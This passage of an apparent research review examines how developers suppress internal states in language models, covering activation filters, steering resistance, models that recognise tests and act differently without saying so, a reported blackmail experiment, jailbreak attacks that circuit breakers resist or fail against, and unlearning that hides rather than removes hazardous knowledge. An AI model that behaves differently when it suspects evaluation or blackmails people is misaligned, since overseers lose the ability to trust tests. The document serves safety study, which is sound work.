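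Restarting the reply removes the false sentence, but the request remains and may lead the model to the same plan. The developer could instead stop later tokens from attending to the ones where the flagged state was strongest. But as *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) points out, a late mask leaves in place whatever the model computed before it, so other tokens may already hold a copy of the flagged state. The developer could also edit the stored states directly. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) does this once, after the model has read the prompt, and every later token attends to the changed keys and values. The method is for steering, but a filter could use the same operation on tokens it had missed.

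### How much the stored states matter

An experiment that swapped stored states between models is similar to the token-40 case. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) trained three models with up to 8 billion weights to show new behaviours, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests. They then had each original model write its answer using the keys and values that its trained version had computed for the prompt. The original model often showed the trained behaviour, even though its own weights had not changed.

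Harmful tendencies transferred too. One Qwen model, trained on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the original never did. When the original used the trained model's stored states for both the prompt and the answer, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time. In the other direction, trained models mostly lost their new habits and tendencies when they wrote with the original model's stored states. Skills such as extracting records into a data format instead depended mainly on the weights in use while the model was writing.

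Much of the effect came from a few tokens, especially the formatting tokens between the user's message and the answer. For harmful tendencies, swapping the stored state of the last prompt token made a large difference. A filter that starts with the first token of the reply could therefore be too late. Loos and Eberle caution that models seemed to rely less on stored states after heavier training, so the results may not apply to behaviour learned in some other way.

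Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated the effect of stored states from the effect of text. They had models write about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". While a model wrote about one zone, they steered the model towards a positive or negative emotional state. They then switched the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone.

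Steering changed what the models wrote, and that text alone affected the choice when the researchers ran it through the model again without steering. Keeping the stored states from the steered run affected the choice further, although the text was identical. To rule out the influence of steered writing, the researchers repeated the test with text that the model had written normally, and steered the model only while it read that text back. The stored states still shifted the choice, and stronger steering shifted it more. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects. The result was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

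So both routes exist, at least for a state that researchers add. Other evidence suggests that stored states sometimes matter very little. *VERS* (2026) steered reasoning models to express less doubt, editing activations only at breaks in the text. It ran the same answers through the model with and without the edits. The edits strongly affected the tokens right after an edited break, about 1% of the total, but the edited states barely affected the others. The steering removed about 99% of the detectable doubt, and its effect didn't fade over a long answer.

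These results can be reconciled because *VERS* edited very few tokens, so nearly all the stored states were normal, whereas Berg and Kaiser steered half of the model's turns. In the refund example, the untouched tokens include the entire request. *VERS* also repeated its edit at every break, so it didn't need the stored states to carry the effect forward. This is a reason to keep a filter on for the whole reply rather than assume that one edit will last.

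A single edit can have a small effect after it is removed. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) edited one value in a model just before the model wrote a number, then removed the edit before the second digit. Copying the resulting stored states from two layers into an unedited run reduced the model's preference for its original second digit from 0.39 to 0.10 on a logarithmic scale, but the model still chose that digit.

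A developer could adapt Berg and Kaiser's design to find out how a filter fails. In the refund example, the model would continue from token 40 with the filter on, under three conditions:

| Opening of the reply | Stored states of tokens 1 to 39 |
|---|---|
| "Your refund went out on Monday" | As first computed |
| "Your refund went out on Monday" | Recomputed with the filter on |
| A neutral greeting | Recomputed with the filter on |

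If the model makes fewer new false claims in the second condition than in the first, the old stored states were helping to preserve the deception. If it makes even fewer in the third, the false opening was also helping to preserve it.

### Restarting after a wrong turn

Sometimes a model visibly recovers from steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models simple questions, such as how to organise a closet, while adding a sparse autoencoder feature for an irrelevant concept to their activations at every token of the answer. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability with a feature for body positions added, it began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and, with the feature still active, gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability that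 included a stray reference to a law of optics.

The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance. To measure it, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 find every place where a model explicitly started again, and score each attempt from 0 to 100. They counted an answer as resistance only if the last attempt scored higher than the first. They tuned the strength of the addition for each feature so that first attempts averaged about 30 points, because weak additions had little effect and strong ones produced gibberish.

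Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and improved in 3.8%. The other four models, a smaller Llama and three Gemma models, restarted and improved in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers, so the steering caused them. The result doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, because Llama-3.3-70B also restarted and improved in 3.6% of 278 answers when steered with directions computed from random Wikipedia articles.

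Reading its own off-topic text can be enough to make a model start its answer again, so a restart doesn't by itself show that the model noticed something wrong in its activations. The researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted 7 to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Steering made recovery harder. With steering on throughout, the model restarted only 2 to 3% of the time on the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

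If a filter switches off when the detector's reading falls, the model continues without the edit, but the user's question and its own odd answer are still in its context. Llama recovered best under these conditions.

A further experiment asked why answers stayed on topic after a restart, even though the steering continued. The researchers took 447 answers in which the model had recovered and scored only the later text, using a different scale:

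| What came before the scored text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| An on-topic opening of matched length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic opening raised the score by 21.8 points, and the model's own correction raised it by 45.8, so on-topic text in general explains about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from an internal process that resists the steering. Selection may also explain part of it, since these were answers in which the correction had worked, and the comparison texts were not selected for good results.

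The researchers found internal features that contribute to restarts. They compared activations on correct question-answer pairs with activations on shuffled pairs, picked out 26 features whose activations differed, and ablated them while steering the model. The table also includes a test in which the prompt told the model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting.

| Llama-3.3-70B, steered | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
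|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 chosen features ablated | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features ablated | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Prompt asks for self-monitoring | 31.7% | 14.8% |

The drop from 3.8% to 2.8% is unlikely to be chance, because the first two rows each cover nearly 5,000 answers. The comparison with random features, which were active about as often and as strongly, makes general damage to the model an unlikely cause. But most restarts still happened after the ablation, and only about half of the 26 features were more active on off-topic text, so these features are hardly a dedicated error detector. A check on 20 new questions adds little evidence, because improved answers fell only from 12 of 239 to 9 of 238.

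The self-monitoring prompt quadrupled the number of restarts, but still only about half of them improved the answer. Training the smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but each restart was no more likely to succeed. An ordinary instruction such as "check your work as you go" could still change how well a suppression filter works.

Even the most resistant model recovered in fewer than 4% of its steered answers. This count leaves out answers that drifted back to the subject without an explicit restart. The researchers tried to count those using another language model as a judge, but its ratings were too generous compared with a person's. All five models are also old now. Newer reasoning models often correct themselves without any steering, so they might recover more often, but that would need testing.

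More importantly, a model that can resist an added concept may not be able to restore a removed one, because a removal may not leave the obvious evidence in the text that an addition does, such as body positions in an explanation of probability. In the earlier "Daniel" example, the filtered model wrote a kind reply with correct instructions for a bank transfer, and a model that reread it would see no reason to start again. Recovery is still possible because the suspicious details would remain in the user's message, but these experiments can't show how likely it is. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues also did not test any safety-related concepts, such as honesty or evaluation awareness.

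### When the model doesn't mention the test

A model can also recognise a test and act on it without writing about it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined how far such behaviour depends on the model mentioning the test. The researchers used a model trained to behave differently in tests and split the usual direction for evaluation awareness into two parts, one reflecting the model's recognition of its situation and the other its choice of action. When they steered the model along a recognition direction, it behaved more as it did in tests, but its remarks about tests didn't increase in proportion.

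In runs that combined steering with ablation, the researchers still found that a model's statements that it was being tested reinforced the change in its behaviour. This fits how models write, since a sentence such as "this looks like a test" becomes part of the text that every later token can attend to. In the other direction, Heidari and colleagues found that steering activations towards evaluation awareness made models write more about being tested, though the increase varied by model. An internal state can therefore lead a model to write a sentence that then strengthens that state.

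This loop is a problem for a filter that acts only on activations. If the model writes at token 30 that it is probably in a test, and the filter starts at token 40, the sentence stays in the context and may restore what the filter removes. Text can influence a model more than steering does. Donnelly and colleagues found this with a model that prints a special marker more often when its prompt resembles an evaluation. Telling the model in the system prompt that this was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero on every dataset. Steering vectors were less effective than such prompts.

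The loop also makes Neel Nanda's objection to the blackmail experiment more plausible, because keeping words such as "test" out of the text could by itself have made the model more likely to blackmail.

Filtering only the text has the opposite weakness, because it can leave the behaviour and some trace of the internal state in place. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, also at ICML, trained models to write Python type hints more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until they detected no remarks about being tested. A Nemotron model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller Qwen model used them 65.3 points more often. Probes of the models' internal states, trained on tasks other than coding, could still partly distinguish tests from ordinary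 use, with ranking scores of 0.81 and 0.71.

A developer who wants to suppress awareness of a test therefore has to deal with both the activations and anything the model has already written about the test. The simplest way is probably to cut the reply off before the first such remark and regenerate the rest with the filter on from the start of the prompt. The prompt will still contain the features that revealed the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario, and that deleting instructions that told models to reflect on their situation eliminated the awareness, even in capable models. Where possible, changing the prompt avoids the side effects of editing activations.

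The issue also affects models that were not trained for experiments. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had given an investigator tools for reading the model's activations during safety audits, and a judge scored the findings. In 43% of transcripts, the readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These scores depend on a judge's interpretation, and cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

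### Whether models notice the edit itself

The restart experiments showed that a model doesn't need to detect an edit to recover from it. But a model that can detect edits could infer from one that someone is testing it, which is another problem for testers.

In the usual experiment, researchers add the representation of a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found that models sometimes noticed the addition and named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best of the models tested, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

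A model's answers may also understate what it has detected. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier context, even though its activations showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model was less good at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected, and its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about this out of a possible 3.17.

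Critics argue that a model can give the right answers in these experiments without any introspection, because an injected vector disturbs its output and might make "yes" more likely whatever the question. *Introspection or entropy?* checks for this by asking unrelated factual questions during the injection, and concludes that current open models don't meet its criteria for introspection.

The broadest assessment so far, *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026), is also sceptical. Shiller repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors can account for much of what looks like self-knowledge. Only developers can examine the models that are the most plausible candidates for real introspection, so there is still no definite answer.

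In a behavioural test, Berg and Kaiser told one model, OLMo-2-32B, that they had applied an "adjustment", without explaining what it did, and gave it tools to control the steering. The model removed negative steering more often than steering in random directions, and more often when the steering was stronger. But it had already written some text under the adjustment, so it could have been reacting to that text rather than to its activations.

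It is well established that an edit can leave traces that affect what a model does later, but much less clear that models recognise those traces as the result of an edit. Testers who suppress evaluation awareness can check for this recognition by making random edits of the same size and seeing whether the model becomes more suspicious. They shouldn't rely on detection rates from the injection experiments, because those experiments all added a concept, and noticing a missing concept may be much harder.

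## When suppression is trained into the weights

A filter that edits activations has to keep running while the model writes, and anyone with a copy of the weights can switch it off. A developer can avoid both problems by training the model itself to disrupt the flagged state. The trained model needs no detector or threshold, but it also raises no alarm, so the developer has no record of when the disruption happens.

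Two methods of this kind appeared in 2024. Circuit breakers are meant to stop a model from writing harmful replies, and RMU is meant to make it forget hazardous knowledge. Both train the model on a mixture of harmful and harmless text and score it by its activations instead of its words.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that ordinary refusal training leaves in place the internal states that produce harmful text, so a jailbreak that gets past the refusal can reach them. Developers can also train on known attacks, but new attacks often still work. The researchers therefore targeted the activations a model has while it is writing something harmful. They argue that these activations don't depend on which attack led to them, so a developer needs examples of each kind of harmful output but not of every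 attack.

The training data come in two sets. One contains harmful text, and the other contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful. In models that already refuse well, a harmful request would mostly trigger a refusal, so for these models the researchers deleted the requests and kept only the harmful replies. They also added examples of refusals to the harmless set to preserve the models' ability to refuse.

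Let $h_{\text{old}}$ be the original model's activation on a piece of text and $h_{\text{new}}$ the activation of the model in training. Harmful text contributes the first of these losses and harmless text the second:

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h_{\text{new}} \cdot h_{\text{old}}}{\lVert h_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{old}}\rVert}\right), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

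The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two activations. If the original activation is $(3, 4)$, the first loss starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the new activation is at right angles to it, for example at $(4, -3)$. Because of the maximum, turning the activation further doesn't lower the loss. On harmless text, any change to the activation increases the second loss, so a shift from $(3, 4)$ to $(3, 5)$ adds 1. At the start of training, all the weight is on the first loss. Halfway through, the first loss has three times the weight of the second, and by the end the two have equal weight.

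Training can minimize the first loss by changing the harmful activations without deleting the information in them. Suppose it turned every harmful activation by 90 degrees, so that $(3, 4)$ became $(4, -3)$ and $(4, 3)$ became $(3, -4)$. The loss would be zero, but any two of these activations would be as far apart as before, and a newly trained probe could still tell them apart. The change should still stop the harmful reply, because later layers read the old directions, where little of the signal remains.

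The researchers tested the method on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Prompts refined by another model (PAIR) | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Computer-generated suffix (GCG) | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
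| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Attacker alters the input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Scores on general tests hardly changed. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, the Llama model's score fell from 8.05 to 8.00. A version of Mistral trained against the GCG suffix attack complied 7.8% of the time under that attack, slightly less often than with circuit breakers. But it complied 46.9% of the time when the attacker wrote the start of the reply, and it scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench. This supports the argument that it is better to target the harmful state than a particular attack.

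The reported robustness against attackers with access to the model's internals held up less well. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, July 2024) made a few simple changes to the attack on input embeddings and broke the protected models every time.

### RMU and its predecessor

Unlearning is more ambitious, as it aims to remove hazardous knowledge from the model so that no prompt can draw it out. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) provided a way to measure unlearning and a method for attempting it. The benchmark's first version has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost over $200,000 to develop. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the experts who wrote the questions chose facts that lead up to hazardous knowledge, are closely related to it or form part of it.

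The first version of the paper also proposed an unlearning method called CUT. Its developers computed a vector $v$ by subtracting the model's activation on "You are an expert at penetration testing" from its activation on "You are a novice at penetration testing", and did the same for other hazardous topics. Training then moved the activations on hazardous text in the novice direction. A later version of the paper replaced CUT with RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which uses a random vector $u$ instead:

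$$L_{\text{CUT}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}} - (h_{\text{old}} + c\,v) \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}} - c\,u \rVert^2$$

Here $c$ sets the size of the push. RMU's vector stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ is large, so hazardous text produces a large activation in a direction that carries no information for the later layers. Both methods add a second loss that keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values.

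CUT's target is the old activation plus a shift, so a model that met it exactly would keep all the information in the old activation. RMU's target is the same for all hazardous text, so a model that met it exactly would carry no information at that layer about the text's content. But neither loss acts directly on the stored facts. A model can satisfy either one by detecting hazardous text and disrupting its own activations, while the weights that hold the facts stay much as they were.

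The choice of harmless text may make this outcome more likely. CUT's developers collected harmless texts on biology and computing but got better results with Wikipedia articles, because text too close to the hazardous subject taught the model what it was supposed to forget. But the model can tell Wikipedia articles from hazardous texts just by recognising the general subject, as can a probe trained on hacking and cooking. Training on such different texts could also make the model lose harmless knowledge of the hazardous subject. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* looked for lost harmless knowledge both close to the unlearned material and further away, and reports substantial losses that standard benchmarks miss.

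RMU has since become the standard baseline for new unlearning methods. One alternative uses sparse autoencoder features that are often active on hazardous biology and rarely on harmless biology. Researchers first tried forcing these features to a negative value whenever they were active, and found that RMU did better. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that a modified version of this procedure preserves harmless knowledge better than RMU does. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) builds on RMU but criticises it for disturbing activations without regard to which features carry the hazardous knowledge.

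Measures of success have changed less. *The WMDP Benchmark* assumes that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) still counts lower accuracy on the benchmark's questions as stronger forgetting, and reports scores close to chance.

### A low score with the knowledge still there

That assumption now looks doubtful. In the same month, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been through unlearning for the cybersecurity part of the benchmark, and concluded that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". Detailed figures come from press coverage, in particular *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

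The benchmark's cybersecurity part has 1,987 questions. In the usual test, the model picks A, B, C or D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% they would get by guessing. A second test left out the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. In this test, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

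Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which port secure web traffic uses by default. An unlearned model might choose each letter about a quarter of the time. But if it gives "443" a 2% probability and each wrong answer less than 0.5%, the right answer still ranks first. In that case, training has not removed what distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones, even though the model would usually write something else entirely if a user asked.

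A model with no relevant knowledge should rank the right answer first about a quarter of the time, or somewhat more often if right answers tend to sound more natural. Wording alone seems unlikely to explain why 14 models did so more than half the time. The test also leaves the model unchanged, so the researchers can't have put the knowledge back by accident.

The other nine models may still have had the knowledge. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning had shifted the models' activations in a common direction. Models trained with K-FADE and CUT (apparently the same CUT as above) ranked the right answer first on 32 to 47% of questions. Removing that one direction from the activations raised the share to 72 to 84%. A single direction can't store the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so the knowledge must have been elsewhere in the model. These models started below half and so would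 not have been among the 14, which suggests that the count is too low.

The result also fits CUT's loss, since its target keeps the old activation and adds a shift to it.

### Two ways of hiding an answer

凤凰网 describes two mechanisms. In the first, which Shone and Dunlap call "backdoor"-like, text about cybersecurity triggers a disruption in the model's computation, so the model can't work out the answer normally. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test used this mechanism.

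The second mechanism acts near the output. The answer seems to form about halfway through the layers, and the last layers then suppress it. This pattern appeared in models trained with gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make hazardous text less likely, and with the methods NPO, SimNPO and TAR. Training had increased the activations of some neurons that were already active on all kinds of text. Most of these methods increased them by a factor of 3 to 50, and TAR could increase them by a factor of several hundred.

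The difference between the two mechanisms matters for the three claims about suppression. Under the first, the computation that leads to the answer may break down, but only while the trigger is active. Under the second, the model's behaviour changes while that computation apparently continues. The model retains the facts in both cases.

In several of the models, the researchers also restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning. Some of the suppressed answers then ranked first again. On its own, this is weaker evidence than the ranking test, because the restored values come from the original model and could in principle reintroduce knowledge.

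That is unlikely, given how models store facts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took between 44 and 273, according to 凤凰网. A few dozen neurons are therefore too few to hold many separate facts, but they could easily be part of a switch that hides them.

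Those experiments also give some idea of how a model behaves when a fact is really removed. When the researchers interfered with the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges, another Latin American author, instead of García Márquez. It didn't go silent or write nonsense. A model that has truly lost a fact may therefore give a confident wrong answer, which could mislead people who ask for harmless reasons.

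### Earlier evidence from retraining

Researchers had suspected that unlearning was shallow. In October 2024, Deeb and Roger tested this by retraining unlearned models on some of the facts they should have forgotten, then asking about others. They chose the facts so that knowing the first group would not help in guessing the second.

One of their datasets consisted of invented people with random years of birth. If a model relearns that one person was born in 1973, that doesn't help it work out when another was born. A model that then gets the second person's year right more often than chance must have kept the information in its weights. The other datasets contained the years of major events, general-knowledge questions split into two groups with no subjects in common, and a version of the WMDP questions. They removed WMDP questions that tested a skill or repeated a fact from another question.

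After retraining, accuracy on the second group of facts recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. A model that originally answered 60% of the questions correctly would return to about 53%. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a summary of the study, states that no technique tested could remove a significant fraction of the information.

Feng, Xu and colleagues dispute evidence of this kind. Their paper, *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, points out that some tests put substantial new information into the model. If a model's score rises after a researcher retrains it on hazardous text, the model may have remembered the material or learned it again, so the test can't show that unlearning failed.

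This objection is serious for careless tests, but it is weaker here. Deeb and Roger separated their two groups of facts to rule out relearning. Retraining may have taught the models to answer questions normally again, but that would not help a model that lacked the facts. The ranking test in the neuron study involved no training. The two studies used different methods two years apart and reached the same conclusion, which is better evidence than either figure alone.

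### Recovering facts with questions alone

Both studies required access to the model's weights or its probabilities, which most users don't have. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft Research published on 30 November, is closer to an ordinary user's position. It describes models that seemed to have forgotten specific information when given standard tests, but not when the researchers reworded the questions and prompted the models strategically.

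eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the researchers, from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts, recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. "Up to" means that this was the best result, so it shouldn't be taken as a typical rate. It also can't be compared with the 72 to 84% in the neuron study, which measures how answers rank and not whether a model produces them.

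Feng and colleagues' objection applies to prompts as well as to retraining. A leading question can reveal part of the answer, and a model that never learned the fact might then guess the rest. The natural control is to ask the same questions of a model whose training data never contained the fact, and count only the difference between the two models' scores as recovery.

### When hiding is enough

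Hidden knowledge is not always a problem. When a company runs a model on its own servers, most users can only send it text. They can't retrain the model, remove a direction or compare the probabilities of four answers. If no prompt can produce a suppressed answer, whether the answer is still in the weights makes little practical difference to these users.

Circuit breakers look much better when the attacker is a user of a hosted model. The attack that broke them every time changes the numbers that represent the input, which such a user can't do. Most of the other attacks in the table use only text. The most successful text attack on the protected Llama model, which used another model to refine the prompts, got it to comply 7.5% of the time. This rate is too high for a developer to rely on circuit breakers alone, but adding a classifier could block many of the attacks that still succeed.

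The Microsoft study shows that the argument's weakest point is its assumption that the knowledge stays hidden under every kind of question. A standard test doesn't establish that, and a score near chance on multiple-choice questions is very little evidence of how much determined people can extract using text alone. A developer who wants to rely on hiding should measure how much they can extract, as the red-teamers did with Anthropic's classifiers.

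The argument doesn't apply to models whose weights are public. Anyone can alter such a model, and the developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded. The argument is weaker when a company lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, since fine-tuning on harmless data was enough to undo much of the safety training in Guan and colleagues' experiments. Anyone who steals the weights also gets the knowledge stored in them.

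### Keeping the knowledge out

A more direct approach is to remove hazardous material from the pretraining data. A model that has never been trained on a subject has no knowledge of it to suppress, and it hasn't been trained to suppress answers. A low score on the benchmark is therefore better evidence of missing knowledge than the same score after unlearning, although the ranking test would still be worth running.

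EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* tested this on hazardous biology. Filtering lowered scores on the WMDP biology questions but barely lowered them on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and scores on some other general tests rose. The filters were imprecise, and one that used a list of blocked terms removed about 10% of the training data, yet most benchmarks hardly changed. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

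This is encouraging for developers who release open weights, and EleutherAI presents filtering training data as a safeguard that resists tampering. It should be harder to undo than training a model to hide its knowledge, because someone who wants the missing knowledge has to find suitable text and train the model on it, whereas a model that merely hides the knowledge already contains it. But filtering can't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. If someone pastes a technical paper into the prompt, a capable model may understand it even if its training data contained nothing similar.

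Filtering, like unlearning, can also harm a model in ways that benchmarks miss. A model that lacked knowledge of a narrow subject important to vaccine researchers would score almost as well on a few general tests.

Filtering training data also has practical drawbacks. A developer must decide what to remove before the most expensive stage of training, and may not discover a mistake until afterwards. Labelling so much text accurately is costly, and some hazardous documents will get through. A larger model may need only a few of them to learn something dangerous. The filtered model is also the same for everyone, so a biosecurity laboratory with a legitimate need for the removed knowledge can't get it from the model.

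Anthropic researchers have been working on alternatives that address some of these drawbacks. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described experiments with filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In December 2025, it described a way to confine dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's weights during training, so that a developer can easily remove it later. In July 2026, it presented separate modules for different kinds of dual-use knowledge, which a developer can switch on or off. One trained model could then serve the public with a module off and vetted experts with it on.

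This differs from unlearning because the developer decides where the knowledge will go before the model learns it. With unlearning, training has already spread each fact over many neurons, and the developer has to find it there. If confinement works, deleting the module removes the weights that hold the knowledge. But any knowledge that also ends up in the rest of the model will remain, so the tests for hidden knowledge apply here too.

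Anthropic has not tested the module method, called GRAM, at the scale of its most capable models or used it in any Claude model. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks. Anthropic also notes that some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method, including filtering, can separate them cleanly. For example, a model that can find and fix security flaws in a program already knows much of what it would need to exploit them.

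## Using suppression or a detector's score during training

Circuit breakers and unlearning act on states a model already has. A developer can also intervene while training a model for some other purpose, to prevent an unwanted trait from forming. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the trait's direction from the activations during training, while preventative steering adds it. The developer turns off the intervention after training, and if the model then shows the trait, it has learned the trait despite the intervention. A developer can instead use a probe's score as a reward or penalty during training, without directly changing the activations.

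Most tests of the two suppression methods concern emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code could also praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated topics. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the code as material for a security course. One explanation is that the models learned how to write such code and also what kind of character writes it.

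A method succeeds here if the model learns the narrow task without the wider misalignment. The narrow task in most of these experiments is harmful, so good task performance means reliably writing insecure code or giving bad advice. Keeping one kind of bad behaviour while preventing the rest is probably harder than preserving performance on a harmless task.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

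Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. The developer first finds a few directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concept. In every training step, the developer projects those directions out of the activations at chosen layers, computes the usual loss from the model's predictions, and updates the weights. Because the projection removes anything along those directions at those layers, strengthening the concept there can't improve the predictions, so the loss doesn't push the weights to strengthen it.

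*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares CAFT's published results with results from its own method, GRASP, on a coding model with 32 billion weights. The misalignment figures leave out incoherent answers.

| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code on new coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
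| None | – | 39.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The better version of CAFT cut misaligned answers to an eighth and kept 83% of what ordinary fine-tuning had taught the model about the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that it deletes a concept the model may need for legitimate reasons. GRASP leaves the activations intact and removes part of each weight update instead. The developer fine-tunes the model once without protection and finds the main output direction $u$ and input direction $v$ of the change in each weight matrix. Then the developer starts again from the original model, replacing each gradient $g$ with

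$$g' = g - (u^\top g\, v)\, u v^\top$$

The amount of misalignment depends heavily on the choice of direction. With a direction computed from labelled answers, misalignment rose from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two. The researchers think the model had learned to represent the same persona along new directions. With GRASP's own directions, misalignment was still zero after three passes.

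They also tried a version of CAFT, using directions found without labels, on a much smaller Qwen model. It cut the misalignment caused by training on bad medical advice from 2.7% to 1.3% without hurting performance on the task. It did little in a more realistic experiment, in which they trained the model on financial advice from Reddit, mostly by right-leaning writers. Training raised the chance of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. This version of CAFT only brought it down to 0.459, while GRASP brought it down to 0.397.

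Removing a concept can also prevent the model from learning the task. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a small set of persona directions in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights before any harmful training. Removing these directions by projection throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. But the model also no longer gave the bad advice it was supposed to learn, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0. Both measurements used the same alignment ratings, so the second result isn't independent of the first. Giving reckless advice in one field may also be part of the trait that the projection removed.

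Timing made a large difference. When Nadaf let the model learn the trait and projected out the same directions only while it wrote its answers, misalignment fell by about a third. Removing the directions from the weight updates, as GRASP does with its own directions, had no effect. GRASP's success may therefore depend on taking its directions from an actual fine-tuning run.

Stopping training early is an alternative that takes less work. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task, on average, before emergent misalignment appeared. According to the same paper, CAFT offers a better trade-off but requires separate interpretability work for each model.

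### Adding the trait to keep it out of the weights

Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering in 2025. It uses a persona vector, which is a direction for a character trait such as evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) or a tendency to make things up. The developer computes the vector by difference in means, using the model's answers to a prompt that asks for the trait and to one that asks for the opposite. In each training step, the developer uses this vector to steer the model towards the trait before computing the loss.

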